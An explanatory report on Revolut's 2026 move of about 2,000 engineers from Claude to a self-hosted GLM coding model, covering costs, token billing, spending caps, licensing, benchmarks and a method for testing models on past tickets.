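# Revolut's move from Claude to a self-hosted AI coding model: what it did, what it saved and how to judge the claim

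## What Revolut changed, and whether it dropped Claude

In 2026 Revolut, a European digital bank, changed the default AI coding model for about 2,000 of its software engineers. Until then it had been paying American companies for AI coding models, chiefly Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The new default is GLM, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Revolut runs it on hardware dedicated to the bank. David Abitbol, who leads AI operations at Revolut, described the change in a conference talk on 13 October 2026 and put the new bill at about a tenth of the old one.

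Three weeks later, the headline of Hale's *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'* (2026), on the technology site TechRadar, said Revolut was "cutting out Claude entirely", but "entirely" is wrong. AI Engineer's *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (2026), the conference's own account of the talk, says that open models are the default for coding and that frontier services (leading closed models sold through their developers' own services, such as Claude, GPT or Google's Gemini) remain available for exceptions. BigGo Finance's *Revolut's David Abitbol Says Self-Hosted GLM Models Cut AI Coding Costs 90%* (2026) adds that Revolut still uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for the hardest problems, along with OpenAI's Codex and Gemini. So Revolut no longer uses Claude as an everyday tool but still uses it in a smaller role, though how much smaller is unclear.

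### From the talk to the headlines

Abitbol spoke for under twelve minutes on the main stage of AI Engineer's New York conference, and few people outside the hall noticed. The response came only after the talk reappeared on YouTube on 29 October, as Baba Aissa explains in *« Utiliser l'IA sans culpabiliser »* (2026). By then its title had changed from "Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank" to "How Revolut Cut AI Coding Costs 90% With Self-Hosted Open Models". Much of the talk is about tuning the hardware and keeping control of the model inside a regulated company, but the new title put the saving first, and most of the coverage led with it.

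BigGo Finance published its write-up the same day. On 3 November the story reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and the French site Numerama, in an article by Baba Aissa. TechRadar and the German site KIberblick followed on 4 November, the latter with Cornelißen's *Revolut hostet seine Coding-KI jetzt selbst* (2026). The next day, China's *Science and Technology Daily* carried the story. 胡's *让2000名工程师使用中国大模型，这家英国企业实现了“词元自由”* (2026) credited the bank with achieving "token freedom", meaning that its engineers no longer had to count the tokens they used. That article drew on The Register and other outlets, so it is at least two steps removed from the talk.

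All this coverage relies on one source, Revolut, which supplied every figure for cost, speed or engineers' output. These include the 60% and 70% improvements that Abitbol reported on two measures of how quickly engineers work. Cornelißen points out that the bank has not disclosed its method for those two. No later statement about the switch by Revolut or Anthropic has come to light. On 14 October, the day after the talk, Constantin reported in *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition* (2026) on a Bloomberg TV interview in which Guillaume Princen made that claim. Princen was talking about open models in general, two weeks before the Revolut video came out, although the date could make his remark look like a reply to Revolut. Constantin adds that the stated position of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is narrower than Princen's.

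### Revolut, Z.ai and the order of events

Revolut started in 2015 and offers payments, saving, investing and currency exchange. In August 2026, Revolut (2026) reported over 80 million retail customers in more than 40 markets (Abitbol put the number of markets at 45). It is regulated as a bank in Europe. According to its job advertisement *Applied AI Engineer*, Revolut employs more than 13,000 people, so the 2,000 engineers are a sizeable minority of the staff.

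The switch that Abitbol described covers coding and related routine tasks, but Revolut uses AI for much else. It has built its own model, PRAGMA, to assess risk and recommend products, a project unrelated to GLM. It also has agents that help staff investigate financial crime. According to *Revolut on the Inference Frontier*, an account by its supplier Nebius, these agents, like the coding work, first relied on proprietary frontier models because the team expected them to handle complex risk assessment better and assumed that prices would fall over time.

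Z.ai, whose Chinese name is Zhipu (智谱), has been bringing out new versions of GLM every few months. Revolut's engineers reached it by way of two American products:

| When | Tool | What happened at Revolut |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Gemini | First rollout; engineers used it to look things up and read documentation |
| About February 2025 | Claude Code | Trial |
| January 2026 | Claude Code | Launch at scale, with limits on spending |
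| About April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Revolut starts to run the model itself |
| By October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Default for about 2,000 engineers; frontier services for exceptions |

The exact months for Gemini and Claude Code come from BigGo Finance, a secondary source that mistakes the conference talk for a podcast, so they deserve some caution. 胡 gives the same order but only approximate dates, with Gemini in early 2025 and Claude Code in early 2026, and says Z.ai released GLM-5.1 in April. If that is right, Revolut began hosting the model within weeks of its release, though GLM did not necessarily become the default in April. Revolut probably moved to GLM-5.3 shortly before the talk, since KIberblick's notice that the model's weights were open is dated 29 August.

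Revolut tested Claude Code for most of a year but launched it at scale only about three months before its first self-hosted GLM. During those three months the bank also limited spending, because some engineers were using large amounts without a clear return. Abitbol's comparison of life before and after GLM therefore starts from a new and rationed rollout. A company whose engineers have used Claude freely for a year or two would have a different starting point.

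Other large companies have also been moving work to open models, though not always the same kinds of work. Databricks, an American data and AI company, has made GLM-5.2 its default for coding, according to a report in *The Times* that 胡 cites. AT&T's developers still use leading closed models to generate code and send lighter jobs, such as summarising existing code, to cheaper open ones, according to *The Pulse*, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter for software engineers. Revolut made a bolder choice than AT&T by giving the coding itself to the open model.

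### What a coding agent does

A language model such as Claude or GLM reads text and writes its response one token at a time. A token is often only part of a word, and it is also the unit of billing. Revolut does only inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. Z.ai does the training, the earlier process that gives GLM its abilities.

Engineers use a coding agent, a program that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code over many steps, because the model cannot do these things on its own. Suppose an engineer asks for a fix to a test that keeps failing. The agent sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a command, such as one to open a file. The agent runs the command, adds the file's contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then replies with another step, such as opening a second file,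 editing the code or rerunning the test. This repeats until the test passes or the engineer steps in.

The harness is the software that does the fetching and sending. Each step usually includes the earlier conversation, so a task can use far more tokens than the few lines of code it produces. The conversation also has to fit in the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once.

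"Dropping Claude" is ambiguous because a company can replace its model and keep its harness, or the reverse. Claude is a model and Claude Code is a harness, and not long ago, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, Anthropic was engineers' preferred supplier of both. Cornelißen explains that Revolut's servers accept requests in the format OpenAI's service uses, so engineers can connect GLM to OpenCode, an independent harness, or to OpenAI's own Codex tools. The tools on an engineer's laptop therefore don't show which company's model is in use. An engineer at the bank may well be using OpenAI's software while a Chinese model writes the code and OpenAI receives nothing for the tokens.

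### Renting answers or running the model

Revolut could make this change because GLM is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights (the numbers set during training) and run the model under the terms of a licence. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so customers can use Claude only through a hosted service.

The files are large. Z.ai's GLM-5, a predecessor of the versions Revolut has used, has 744 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes, or roughly two bytes per parameter, which makes it about twice the size of GLM-4.7 (Willison, *GLM-5*, 2026). That is far more than fits in the memory of a single GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel, as inference requires. Revolut serves GLM-5.3 from 56 Nvidia B200 GPUs.

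Running a model this way, on hardware the user controls, is called self-hosting. The hardware can be bought or rented, and the reports leave some doubt about which Revolut did. Cornelißen writes of the bank's "own" B200s, and Baba Aissa of dedicated servers. Abitbol said "dedicated GPU" on stage, which could mean a purchase or an exclusive rental. Either way, engineers' requests go to machines Revolut has chosen, not to Z.ai, which supplied the weights.

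Self-hosting also changes what the company pays for. A frontier service normally charges by the token, so the bill rises and falls with use. The bill for dedicated hardware is more or less fixed, so the cost per token is that bill divided by the number of tokens the machines process.

Whether self-hosting saves money depends partly on how many tokens a company uses. In an invented example, a service charges $5 per million tokens, and a set of GPUs costs $100,000 a month, including electricity and staff. A company that uses 10 billion tokens a month would pay the service $50,000, while the GPUs would cost it twice as much, or $10 per million tokens. At 100 billion tokens, the service would charge $500,000, while the GPUs would still cost $100,000, or $1 per million. The two options cost the same at 20 billion tokens. This assumes that the GPUs can handle the larger load and that the self-hosted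 model does the job well enough, and neither is certain.

How a company pays for AI also affects how people use it. According to AI Engineer's account, Abitbol presented self-hosting as a way to let engineers use AI much more freely without unpredictable bills. When a company pays per token, every additional request costs money, so managers have a reason to step in when an engineer's usage climbs. With self-hosting, an idle GPU costs as much as a busy one, so limiting use saves nothing until the GPUs are full. After that, engineers have to wait longer or ask for more GPUs.

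## Working out the bill, and what spending caps do

A task for a coding agent usually costs far more than a question to a chatbot, even though both can start with one typed line, because the agent resends the growing conversation at every step instead of answering once. Anthropic warns in its guide to Claude Code costs that one debugging session can use more tokens than a day of chat.

Suppose the first call in a session contains 20,000 tokens, made up of the engineer's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and a few files. If each step adds about 2,000 tokens, the fiftieth call contains about 120,000, which is all the text in the session. But because each call resends the earlier text, the 50 calls add up to about 3.5 million tokens of input, an average of 70,000 per call. Longer sessions cost disproportionately more. Another 50 calls would bring the total to about 12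 million tokens, more than three times as many for twice as many steps.

Caching removes much of this cost. The provider keeps its processed version of the earlier text for a short time and charges much less when the next call reuses it. The bill for a session therefore has three parts:

cost = (uncached input × its price) + (cached input × its price) + (output × its price)

### One session at list prices

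Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends starting with a cheaper model, Claude Opus 5.5, for most everyday coding. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price of Opus 5.5 per million tokens in November 2026 was $4 for uncached input, $0.20 for cached input and $20 for output. If the model writes 800 tokens per call in the session above, it writes 40,000 in all.

Without caching, the input costs 3.5 × $4 = $14.00 and the output 0.04 × $20 = $0.80, a total of $14.80.

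With 90% of the input cached, the uncached part costs 0.35 × $4 = $1.40, the cached part 3.15 × $0.20 = $0.63 and the output $0.80 as before. The total is $2.83, less than a fifth of the uncached price.

Anthropic charges 25% more than the normal input price for text it stores in the cache for five minutes, so storing all the uncached input would add 35 cents.

Whether a 90% cache share is realistic depends on how often the engineer takes breaks. Only about 120,000 of the 3.5 million tokens are new text, so an engineer who worked without a pause could get nearly 97% from the cache. But for customers who pay by the token, the cache lasts only five minutes by default, and the first call after a longer break has to process the whole conversation again. A 90% share allows for about three such breaks. According to Cornelißen, it is also the minimum Abitbol recommends for coding work.

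The output figure is less certain because Anthropic charges the output price for a model's "thinking", the reasoning it writes before it answers. On some settings, this can run to tens of thousands of tokens per request. Even 2,000 extra tokens per call would raise the cost of the cached session from $2.83 to $4.83.

The bill also depends on the model. The table gives prices per million tokens for four Claude models and the cost of the same session on each. The Opus 4.8 prices come from an earlier Anthropic rate card.

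| Model | Uncached input | Cached input | Output | Session, no caching | Session, 90% cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $29.60 | $5.03 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $14.80 | $2.83 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $7.40 | $1.42 |
| Opus 4.8 (earlier) | $5 | $0.50 | $25 | $18.50 | $4.33 |

A cached session on Opus 5.5 costs about a third less than on Opus 4.8, mostly because Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 60%. Any company that measures a saving against a Claude bill from early 2026 is using prices that have since fallen.

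An engineer who ran four of the cached Opus 5.5 sessions a day for 20 working days would cost about $226 a month. That is within the average of $150 to $250 per developer per month that Anthropic gives for its business customers. For 2,000 engineers, the bill would be about $453,000 a month, or nearly $2.4 million without caching.

### Who pays by the token

Individuals can avoid this arithmetic by paying a flat fee. In January 2026, Anthropic's Max plan started at $100 a month and offered either 5 or 20 times the usage allowance of the cheaper Pro plan. The allowance can be worth far more than the fee. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, estimated that he used about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from Anthropic and the same from OpenAI, while paying each company $100.

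Large companies can no longer buy plans like that. Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* says the plan's fee for each user covers access but no usage. Every token is charged separately at standard list prices. A spokesperson told Gizmodo, for *Anthropic is jacking up the price for power users*, that the company introduced this single seat type in February 2026 at $20 per user. For 2,000 engineers, that is $40,000 a month before any usage.

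Older contracts, which included an allowance, move to the new terms at renewal. The change does not apply to businesses with fewer than 150 users, according to a company statement reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Switches to Usage-Based Billing for Enterprise Customers*. The biggest customers can negotiate discounts, so list prices may overstate what a company like Revolut pays.

The Enterprise plan also has no built-in limit on use, according to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*, so the bill can keep rising unless the customer sets one. Engineers used to a flat-rate plan at home may have little idea how much the same habits cost their employer.

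### Revolut's budgets

Abitbol said that some Revolut engineers were spending 1,000 or even 10,000 a month on Claude Code. He did not name the currency, as Cornelißen notes. If he meant dollars, 10,000 would pay for about 3,500 of the cached Opus 5.5 sessions above, or roughly 175 per working day. At the older Opus 4.8 prices, it would pay for more than 100 per working day.

Nobody supervises that many sessions by hand, so something else must have driven the spending, such as very long conversations, poor caching or several agents running at once. Anthropic says that when a company that pays by the token gets an unexpectedly high bill, the cause is usually long sessions that engineers never cleared, or Opus left on as the default model. Groups of agents can also be expensive, and in one mode they use about seven times as many tokens as a normal session.

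Revolut could not see a clear return from its heaviest spenders, so it set strict budgets. Engineers then treated tokens as scarce and saved them for difficult coding, according to AI Engineer. Cornelißen says they kept the agent for the hardest tasks at the end of the quarter and did without it for searching unfamiliar code and for tedious configuration work. Revolut later dropped the budgets, and Abitbol says its figures jumped only once tokens were no longer scarce.

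A spending cap can plausibly reduce use even among people who never reach it. For example, an engineer with a hypothetical budget of $200 a month could run about 70 of the cached sessions. If the engineer used some on configuration files in the first week, too few might remain for a serious fault in the last. A careful engineer would hold some back, and might finish the month with money left over.

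The engineers who were spending 10,000 a month already had plenty of tokens, yet Revolut saw no clear return from them. If plentiful tokens were enough to bring the benefits, these engineers should have shown them first. Abitbol's explanation can still be right if the benefits come from many engineers handing small chores to the agent, not from a few people running enormous jobs. In that case, lifting the budgets should have led more engineers to use the agent each day, for more kinds of work. Abitbol's headline measures, coding time and lead time, cannot show whether that happened.

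There are other reasons why engineers might have used Claude Code so little:

- After only about three months of company-wide access, engineers may still have been learning what to give Claude Code. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Hong recommends that companies sort out access, training and engineers' concerns before they start trying to control costs.
- The budgets may have affected few people. Revolut has not said how high they were or how many engineers reached them.
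- The change of model came at about the same time as the end of the budgets. AI Engineer points out that Revolut's comparison does not separate the new model from other causes.

A company could cheaply test whether its caps were to blame by lifting the cap for a randomly chosen half of its engineers, keeping everyone on the same model, and comparing how often the two groups used the agent and for what. If the uncapped group started delegating small chores, the cap was holding engineers back. If little changed, the company would do better to spend money on training.

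Some evidence from other companies suggests that budgets change behaviour, though not always for the better. One engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer that colleagues at a company with no real budget limit used a costly high-effort setting even for trivial jobs, and that the most active developers were spending hundreds of dollars a day. By contrast, a senior developer at a games studio of about 5,000 people said the studio had still not rolled out Claude Code because it considered $200 a month per developer too expensive. Removing a limit encourages people to use AI for small tasks, as Abitbol says, but some of that use is waste.

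### Uber's cap and Microsoft's change of tool

Uber initially encouraged the use of AI tools by ranking its teams on an internal leaderboard of usage, and it reportedly spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months (Angelo, 2026, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*). Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said he could not yet link the growing use of Claude Code to more useful features for customers.

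Uber's budget may have run out partly because it was out of date. Willison points out that Uber would have set it in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the typical cost of Claude Code with Sonnet 4 at $50 to $60 per developer per month. Anthropic's current average is $150 to $250. A company that had budgeted $55 a month for each developer and then spent $200 would have used up the year's money in a little over three months. Uber's real figures are not public, but its budget could have run out by April without reckless use by its engineers.

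Uber then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, a spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Spending on one tool does not count towards the limit on another, so an engineer who reaches the Claude Code limit can switch to Cursor, a rival tool.

This cap is loose, at six to ten times Anthropic's average monthly cost per developer. According to Anthropic, 90% of users stay below $30 per active day, which comes to less than $600 over 20 working days. If Uber's engineers spend like Anthropic's other customers, the cap will block few of them. Willison calls the cap a rational response and calculates that an engineer who used up the allowances for two tools would cost Uber $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for its American software engineers.

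Uber's cap and Revolut's budgets therefore probably work differently. Uber's limit of $1,500 per tool stops extreme spending without affecting ordinary users. If Abitbol is right that Revolut's engineers rationed their use even on routine work, Revolut's limits must have been much lower, or its engineers must have worried about them much more.

Microsoft reportedly took another route. In May 2026 it began to cancel most of its direct licences for Claude Code and move its engineers to GitHub Copilot CLI, according to a report in The Verge that Angelo cites. Microsoft owns GitHub, so this is a move to an in-house product. It changes the harness, but not necessarily the company whose model writes the code. Few other companies could get the same benefit from switching. GitHub Copilot moved to token-based billing in the first half of 2026, as imec's *How many devs* notes, so an outside customer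 would still pay by the token.

### What a company can try before it changes model

Caps are the quickest remedy, and they suit AI spending because a few people spend far more than the rest. According to figures quoted by imec, a Belgian research centre, the median employee uses about $140 of AI a year through pay-per-token services, while the 90th percentile is about $7,300 and the 99th nearly $90,000. In a company of 2,000 people with that pattern, the 20 heaviest users would together spend close to $1.8 million or more, and the lighter-spending half of the staff would spend at most about $140,000. A high cap on each person could therefore save a lot of money and inconvenience very few people. Caps also protect against accidents, since without them a single group of agents running out of control can use up a company's entire spending commitment, according to Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway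 spend limits*.

Caps do the most harm when they are low or when the whole organisation shares one. When a user reaches the limit in Anthropic's system, a request already running finishes but the next one fails, so an agent may stop halfway through a task. An organisation-wide limit stops everybody at once, which is why Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise consumption guide* recommends relying mainly on limits for groups and individuals. A company can also give a team a shared monthly pool, so that heavy users can use what light users don't spend.

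A low cap may also restrict the wrong people. Anthropic says the employees who keep reaching their limits are often the ones who have found the most uses for the tool. It gives administrators a "time at limit" measure, which tracks how often people are blocked. Revolut could have used a similar measure to see how many of its engineers were short of tokens, though the measure would have missed those who rationed their use to stay under the limit.

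Requiring approval above a limit is less strict than a hard cap. An engineer who reaches the limit can explain the job and continue once a manager agrees. This lets valuable work go ahead and gives managers some idea of what the money is spent on. However, managers have to answer quickly, because an engineer who must wait until the next day to finish fixing a fault is no better off than one with a hard cap. They also have to consider each request, since approving every one in seconds does not control spending.

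Formal checks can also push some AI use outside the official system. When Sword Health, a digital health company, designed its own controls, it rejected approved-model spreadsheets, monthly access reviews and a checkout process for model access keys. Sword Health's *Reduce enterprise AI costs* explains that each one adds enough friction to have this effect. For a bank, unofficial use is worse than overspending because the bank can lose track of where its code is going.

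Better caching saves money without reducing the quality of the work engineers get. Claude Code already caches automatically, so most companies will already have much of the saving shown in the session above. The remaining saving comes largely from breaks, when the five-minute cache expires. Anthropic also sells a cache that lasts an hour, and storing text in it costs twice the normal input price. If the three breaks in the example all lasted less than an hour, the longer cache would reduce the cost of the session from $3.18, including the five-minute storage surcharge, to about $2.44. For an engineer who never pauses, it would add about 36 cents.

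Sending less text also helps. If the 50 calls in the example belonged to two unrelated tasks, clearing the conversation halfway through would cut the input from 3.5 million tokens to about 2.2 million. Companies can also filter long log files so that the model receives only the lines that report errors. These savings depend on hundreds of people doing this consistently, and an agent may have to reread files after its conversation is cleared.

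Switching to a cheaper model from the same vendor requires no new contract, hardware or security review. Sonnet 5.5 halves the price of the example session. Haiku 5.5, the smallest current Claude model, would reduce it to about 19 cents, even though its prices rise fivefold for calls that exceed 100,000 tokens. Administrators can make a cheaper model the default, restrict expensive models to certain roles or limit how much thinking the model does. Anthropic also offers a 50% discount on requests processed in batches, but this only works for tasks that can wait, not for interactive coding.

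The cheaper model may need more attempts. Each extra step resends a longer conversation, so the savings shrink faster than one would expect from the prices alone. In the example, a Sonnet session would cost as much as the Opus one after about 78 calls, only a little over one and a half times as many as the Opus session used. Any time the engineer spent correcting mistakes would add to the cost.

Anthropic's advice on which model to use is inconsistent. Its guide to Claude Code costs says Sonnet handles most coding tasks well and Opus should be reserved for complex ones, while its guide for large customers recommends Opus as the default in Claude Code. A company would have to try both on its own work and compare the cost per finished task, including failed attempts.

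It could also let software choose a model for each job, which is known as routing. Databricks, whose bills rose early, built tools to manage costs instead of restricting use, as its co-founder Patrick Wendell discussed in Software Engineering Daily's *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale* (2026). Routing spares engineers from thinking about prices, but the software has to recognise a hard task before the model has attempted it, and a task that looks like a small fix can turn out to involve half the codebase.

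## Choosing a replacement model and deciding what stays with Claude

If caps, better caching and cheaper Claude models don't cut the bill enough, a company can look for another supplier's model. Revolut has done so twice, first with GLM-5.1 and then with GLM-5.3.

| | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights available from | 7 or 8 April 2026 | 25 August 2026 |
| Total parameters | 744 billion | 753 billion |
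| Parameters active per token | 40 billion | 40 billion |
| Context window | 200,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Longest output | 128,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Input | Text only | Text only |
| Licence | MIT | Z.ai's own |

Most of these figures come from Z.ai's code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, its documentation for *GLM-5.1* and *GLM-5.3*, and its model card, also titled *GLM-5.3*. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.1* dates the release of GLM-5.1 to 7 April, while NVIDIA (2026) dates it to 8 April. NVIDIA also lists 754 billion parameters for GLM-5.1, so the two models are probably the same size.

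Both are "mixture of experts" models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The GPUs have to hold all 753 billion parameters in memory but use only about 40 billion of them to process each token. This makes the model much cheaper to run than one of the same size that uses every parameter for each token.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026), it has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Z.ai improved it by greatly expanding post-training. In this later stage, a model practises tasks and the training software rewards success. Z.ai's score on DeepSWE, a set of coding tasks, rose from 46.2 to 66.9. A company that hosts its own model can therefore gain a lot from an upgrade without buying more GPUs.

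Z.ai held back the weights at first because GLM-5.3 had become unexpectedly good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) in the newsletter The Batch.

### The licence for GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and earlier versions under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the software for free, change it and sell it. The GLM-5.3 licence mostly follows the MIT text but adds a condition. A company must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially if it or an affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business and their combined revenue exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes the condition in full.

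The $10 billion is total revenue, not just revenue from AI, but a company must also offer "Model as a Service" to trigger the review. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the licence file, defines this as giving third parties access to inference or fine-tuning with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Products that build the model into specific features don't count. Revolut runs GLM for its own engineers, so the condition should not apply to it.

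Big cloud providers are the companies most likely to need a review. An ordinary company might notice the clause only if its usual provider decided not to offer GLM-5.3. A subsidiary of a large group that sells model access should take legal advice, because the English text does not define "affiliates". Brand and Lambert point out that the Chinese text uses a term defined in Chinese law.

Google and Meta have moved to a permissive standard licence for their open models, while the leading Chinese developers have become more restrictive. A company that relies on Chinese models should therefore read the licence before each upgrade. If a new version has unacceptable terms, the company can keep running the old one.

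### How GLM-5.3 compares with Claude and GPT

Z.ai's model card, from August 2026, compares GLM-5.3 with the closed models of that summer. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (coding) | 66.9 | 58.0 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.2 | 85.0 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| Toolathlon Verified (use of tools) | 73.0 | 76.2 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
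| AutomationBench 1.0.6 (office workflows) | 48.2 | 41.0 | 46.2 | 45.8 |

GLM-5.3 clearly beats Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE but trails the other two. Terminal Bench 2.1 is now too easy to separate these models. Even GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on it. On the harder Terminal Bench 3.0, GLM-5.2 scored 4.6 and GLM-5.3 scored 28.3.

Z.ai ran these tests in generous conditions. For DeepSWE, it gave the model up to six hours per task and a context of 400,000 tokens. The card's instructions for reproducing the scores also call for maximum reasoning effort, which an engineer waiting for an answer may not want to use. *GLM-5.3*, by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the model a score of 32 at maximum effort and 23 at low effort, which takes less than half as long. Revolut has not said which setting its engineers use.

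The newer closed models have pulled further ahead. In August, The Batch reported scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index of 60 for GLM-5.3, 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis then revised the index. In September, according to a post archived by The Code, GLM-5.3 scored 44 and Opus 5 scored 51, while Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 53. The gap between GLM-5.3 and Opus 5 grew from three points to seven solely because the tests changed, since the models were the same.

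GLM-5.3's score of 32 comes from an even newer version of the index, as it stood on 1 December. Artificial Analysis also lists GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Fable 5.1 at 50. If those scores come from the same version, GLM-5.3 is now 25 points behind GPT-6 Astra and 18 behind Fable 5.1, both of which were already on sale in September.

Estimates of the general gap between open and closed models vary with the tests used. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a spring 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on tests they can see, so the longer estimate is probably the better guide for a company with private code.

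Even an eight-month gap may be acceptable, because a company whose engineers were happy with Claude in January 2026 could expect an open model of similar quality by September. Z.ai says GLM-5.1 was already roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 in April. But the company's engineers would miss out on what they could have done with newer Claude models, which matters most on the hardest tasks.

### Why the price per token misleads

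In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both had list prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra matched Fable 5.1 on its Coding Agent Index at about 60% of the cost per task, mainly because Astra used fewer tokens than any other agent in the index.

The cost of a task can rise even after a price cut. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, it cut the price of cached input by 75%. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the cost per task on the Intelligence Index still rose by 20%, from $3.14 to $3.76, because the new model produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens.

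Buying GLM at Z.ai's list prices would also save less than those prices suggest. The Batch gives them as $1.40 per million tokens for uncached input, $0.26 for cached input and $4.40 for output. At those rates, the 50-call session from the previous section, with 90% of its input cached, would cost about $1.49, compared with $2.83 on Opus 5.5 and $1.42 on Sonnet 5.5. Z.ai charges less than a quarter of the Opus price for output, but most of the tokens in the session are cached input, for which Z.ai charges more than Anthropic. A company that bought GLM from Z.ai's own service would therefore save far less than 90% on such a session, and would have to run the model itself to save that much.

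A better measure than the price per token is the cost of each task that an engineer accepts, including failed attempts and the time spent checking:

cost per accepted task = (tokens per attempt + review per attempt) ÷ share of attempts accepted

In this invented example, the open model's tokens cost a tenth as much, but it uses three times as many and fails more often. An engineer who costs $90 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing each attempt.

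| | Frontier model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | $3.00 | $0.90 |
| Review per attempt | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Share of attempts accepted | 80% | 60% |
| Cost per accepted task, tokens only | $3.75 | $1.50 |
| Cost per accepted task, tokens and review | $22.50 | $26.50 |

The extra tokens and failures reduce the saving on tokens from 90% to 60%. Once the engineer's time is included, the open model is 18% more expensive, and it would need an acceptance rate of about 71% to break even. A finance department that looked only at the token bill would miss this, because on tokens alone the open model stays cheaper until its acceptance rate falls to 24%.

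The result depends heavily on how long the review takes. With the same acceptance rates, the open model is cheaper if an engineer can check each attempt in less than 3.6 minutes. The open model is therefore better suited to small chores, such as changing a configuration file. It is also better suited to jobs that use a huge number of tokens. If each attempt used $9 of tokens on the open model and $30 on the frontier model, an accepted task would cost $40 with the open model and about $56 with the frontier model, even with a ten-minute review.

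Good automated tests can restore the saving. If the tests reject every bad attempt before an engineer sees it, the engineer reviews only one attempt per task, and the costs become $16.50 for the open model and $18.75 for the frontier model. A company with poor tests would have to pay engineers to find the same failures.

The formula assumes that each attempt is independent, but a model that has failed a task once is likely to fail it again in the same way. A low acceptance rate therefore often costs more than the formula predicts, because an engineer eventually has to take over or send the task to a better model. The formula also leaves out faults that reviewers miss, which can cost a bank far more than the tokens.

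Speed also matters if the engineer has to wait. In Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, GLM-5.3 took about 17 minutes per task and Sonnet 5 about seven. Those times come from public services, so a model running on a company's own GPUs could be faster or slower. Abitbol says Revolut's engineers increasingly start several tasks at once and come back when they finish, which makes a slow model less of a problem.

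### Testing a model on past tickets

A company can't learn its own acceptance rate from a public benchmark, and the published accounts of Abitbol's talk contain no direct comparison of GLM and Claude on Revolut's code. A company can compare models on its own code by using tickets (written requests for fixes and features) that its engineers have already completed.

1. **Choose the sample.** Pick about 200 recent tickets at random, with a fixed share from each kind of work, such as bug fixes, configuration and new features. If someone picks them by hand, the sample will probably contain too many tidy ones.
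2. **Restore the old code.** Give each model the code as it was before the fix. Remove the later history and restrict internet access so that the agent can't look up the answer. Z.ai took similar precautions in its own security tests.
3. **Keep the conditions equal.** Use the same harness, tools and time limit for both models. Set the reasoning effort to the level engineers would use in practice, and test the open model on the hardware and settings planned for it.
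4. **Run the tests.** Check each attempt with the tests that the original engineer wrote, which the model should not have seen.
5. **Review blind.** Remove the models' names, shuffle the attempts and ask engineers who know the code whether they would merge each one. Include some of the original human changes, because reviewers who reject many of those are being too strict.
6. **Record the costs.** For each attempt, note the tokens of each type, the running time and the minutes of review. Then work out the cost per accepted task for each kind of work.

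The sample has to be fairly large. With 50 tickets per model, a measured difference between 80% and 70% has a margin of error of about 17 points, so it could easily be chance. With 200, the margin is about eight points. Using the same tickets for both models usually narrows the margin a little. At ten minutes per attempt, reviewing both models' work on 200 tickets takes about 67 hours, or $6,000 at the rate used above. That is a small expense for a decision that affects 2,000 engineers, and the company can use the same tickets again when the next version of GLM comes out.

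The choice of harness can change the result almost as much as the choice of model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, NVIDIA lists GLM-5.1 at 63.5% in one setup and 69.0% in Claude Code. That is a difference of 5.5 points, compared with the 7.3 points GLM-5.1 gained over GLM-5. A company that tests GLM in Claude Code and then moves its engineers to OpenCode may get worse results than it expected.

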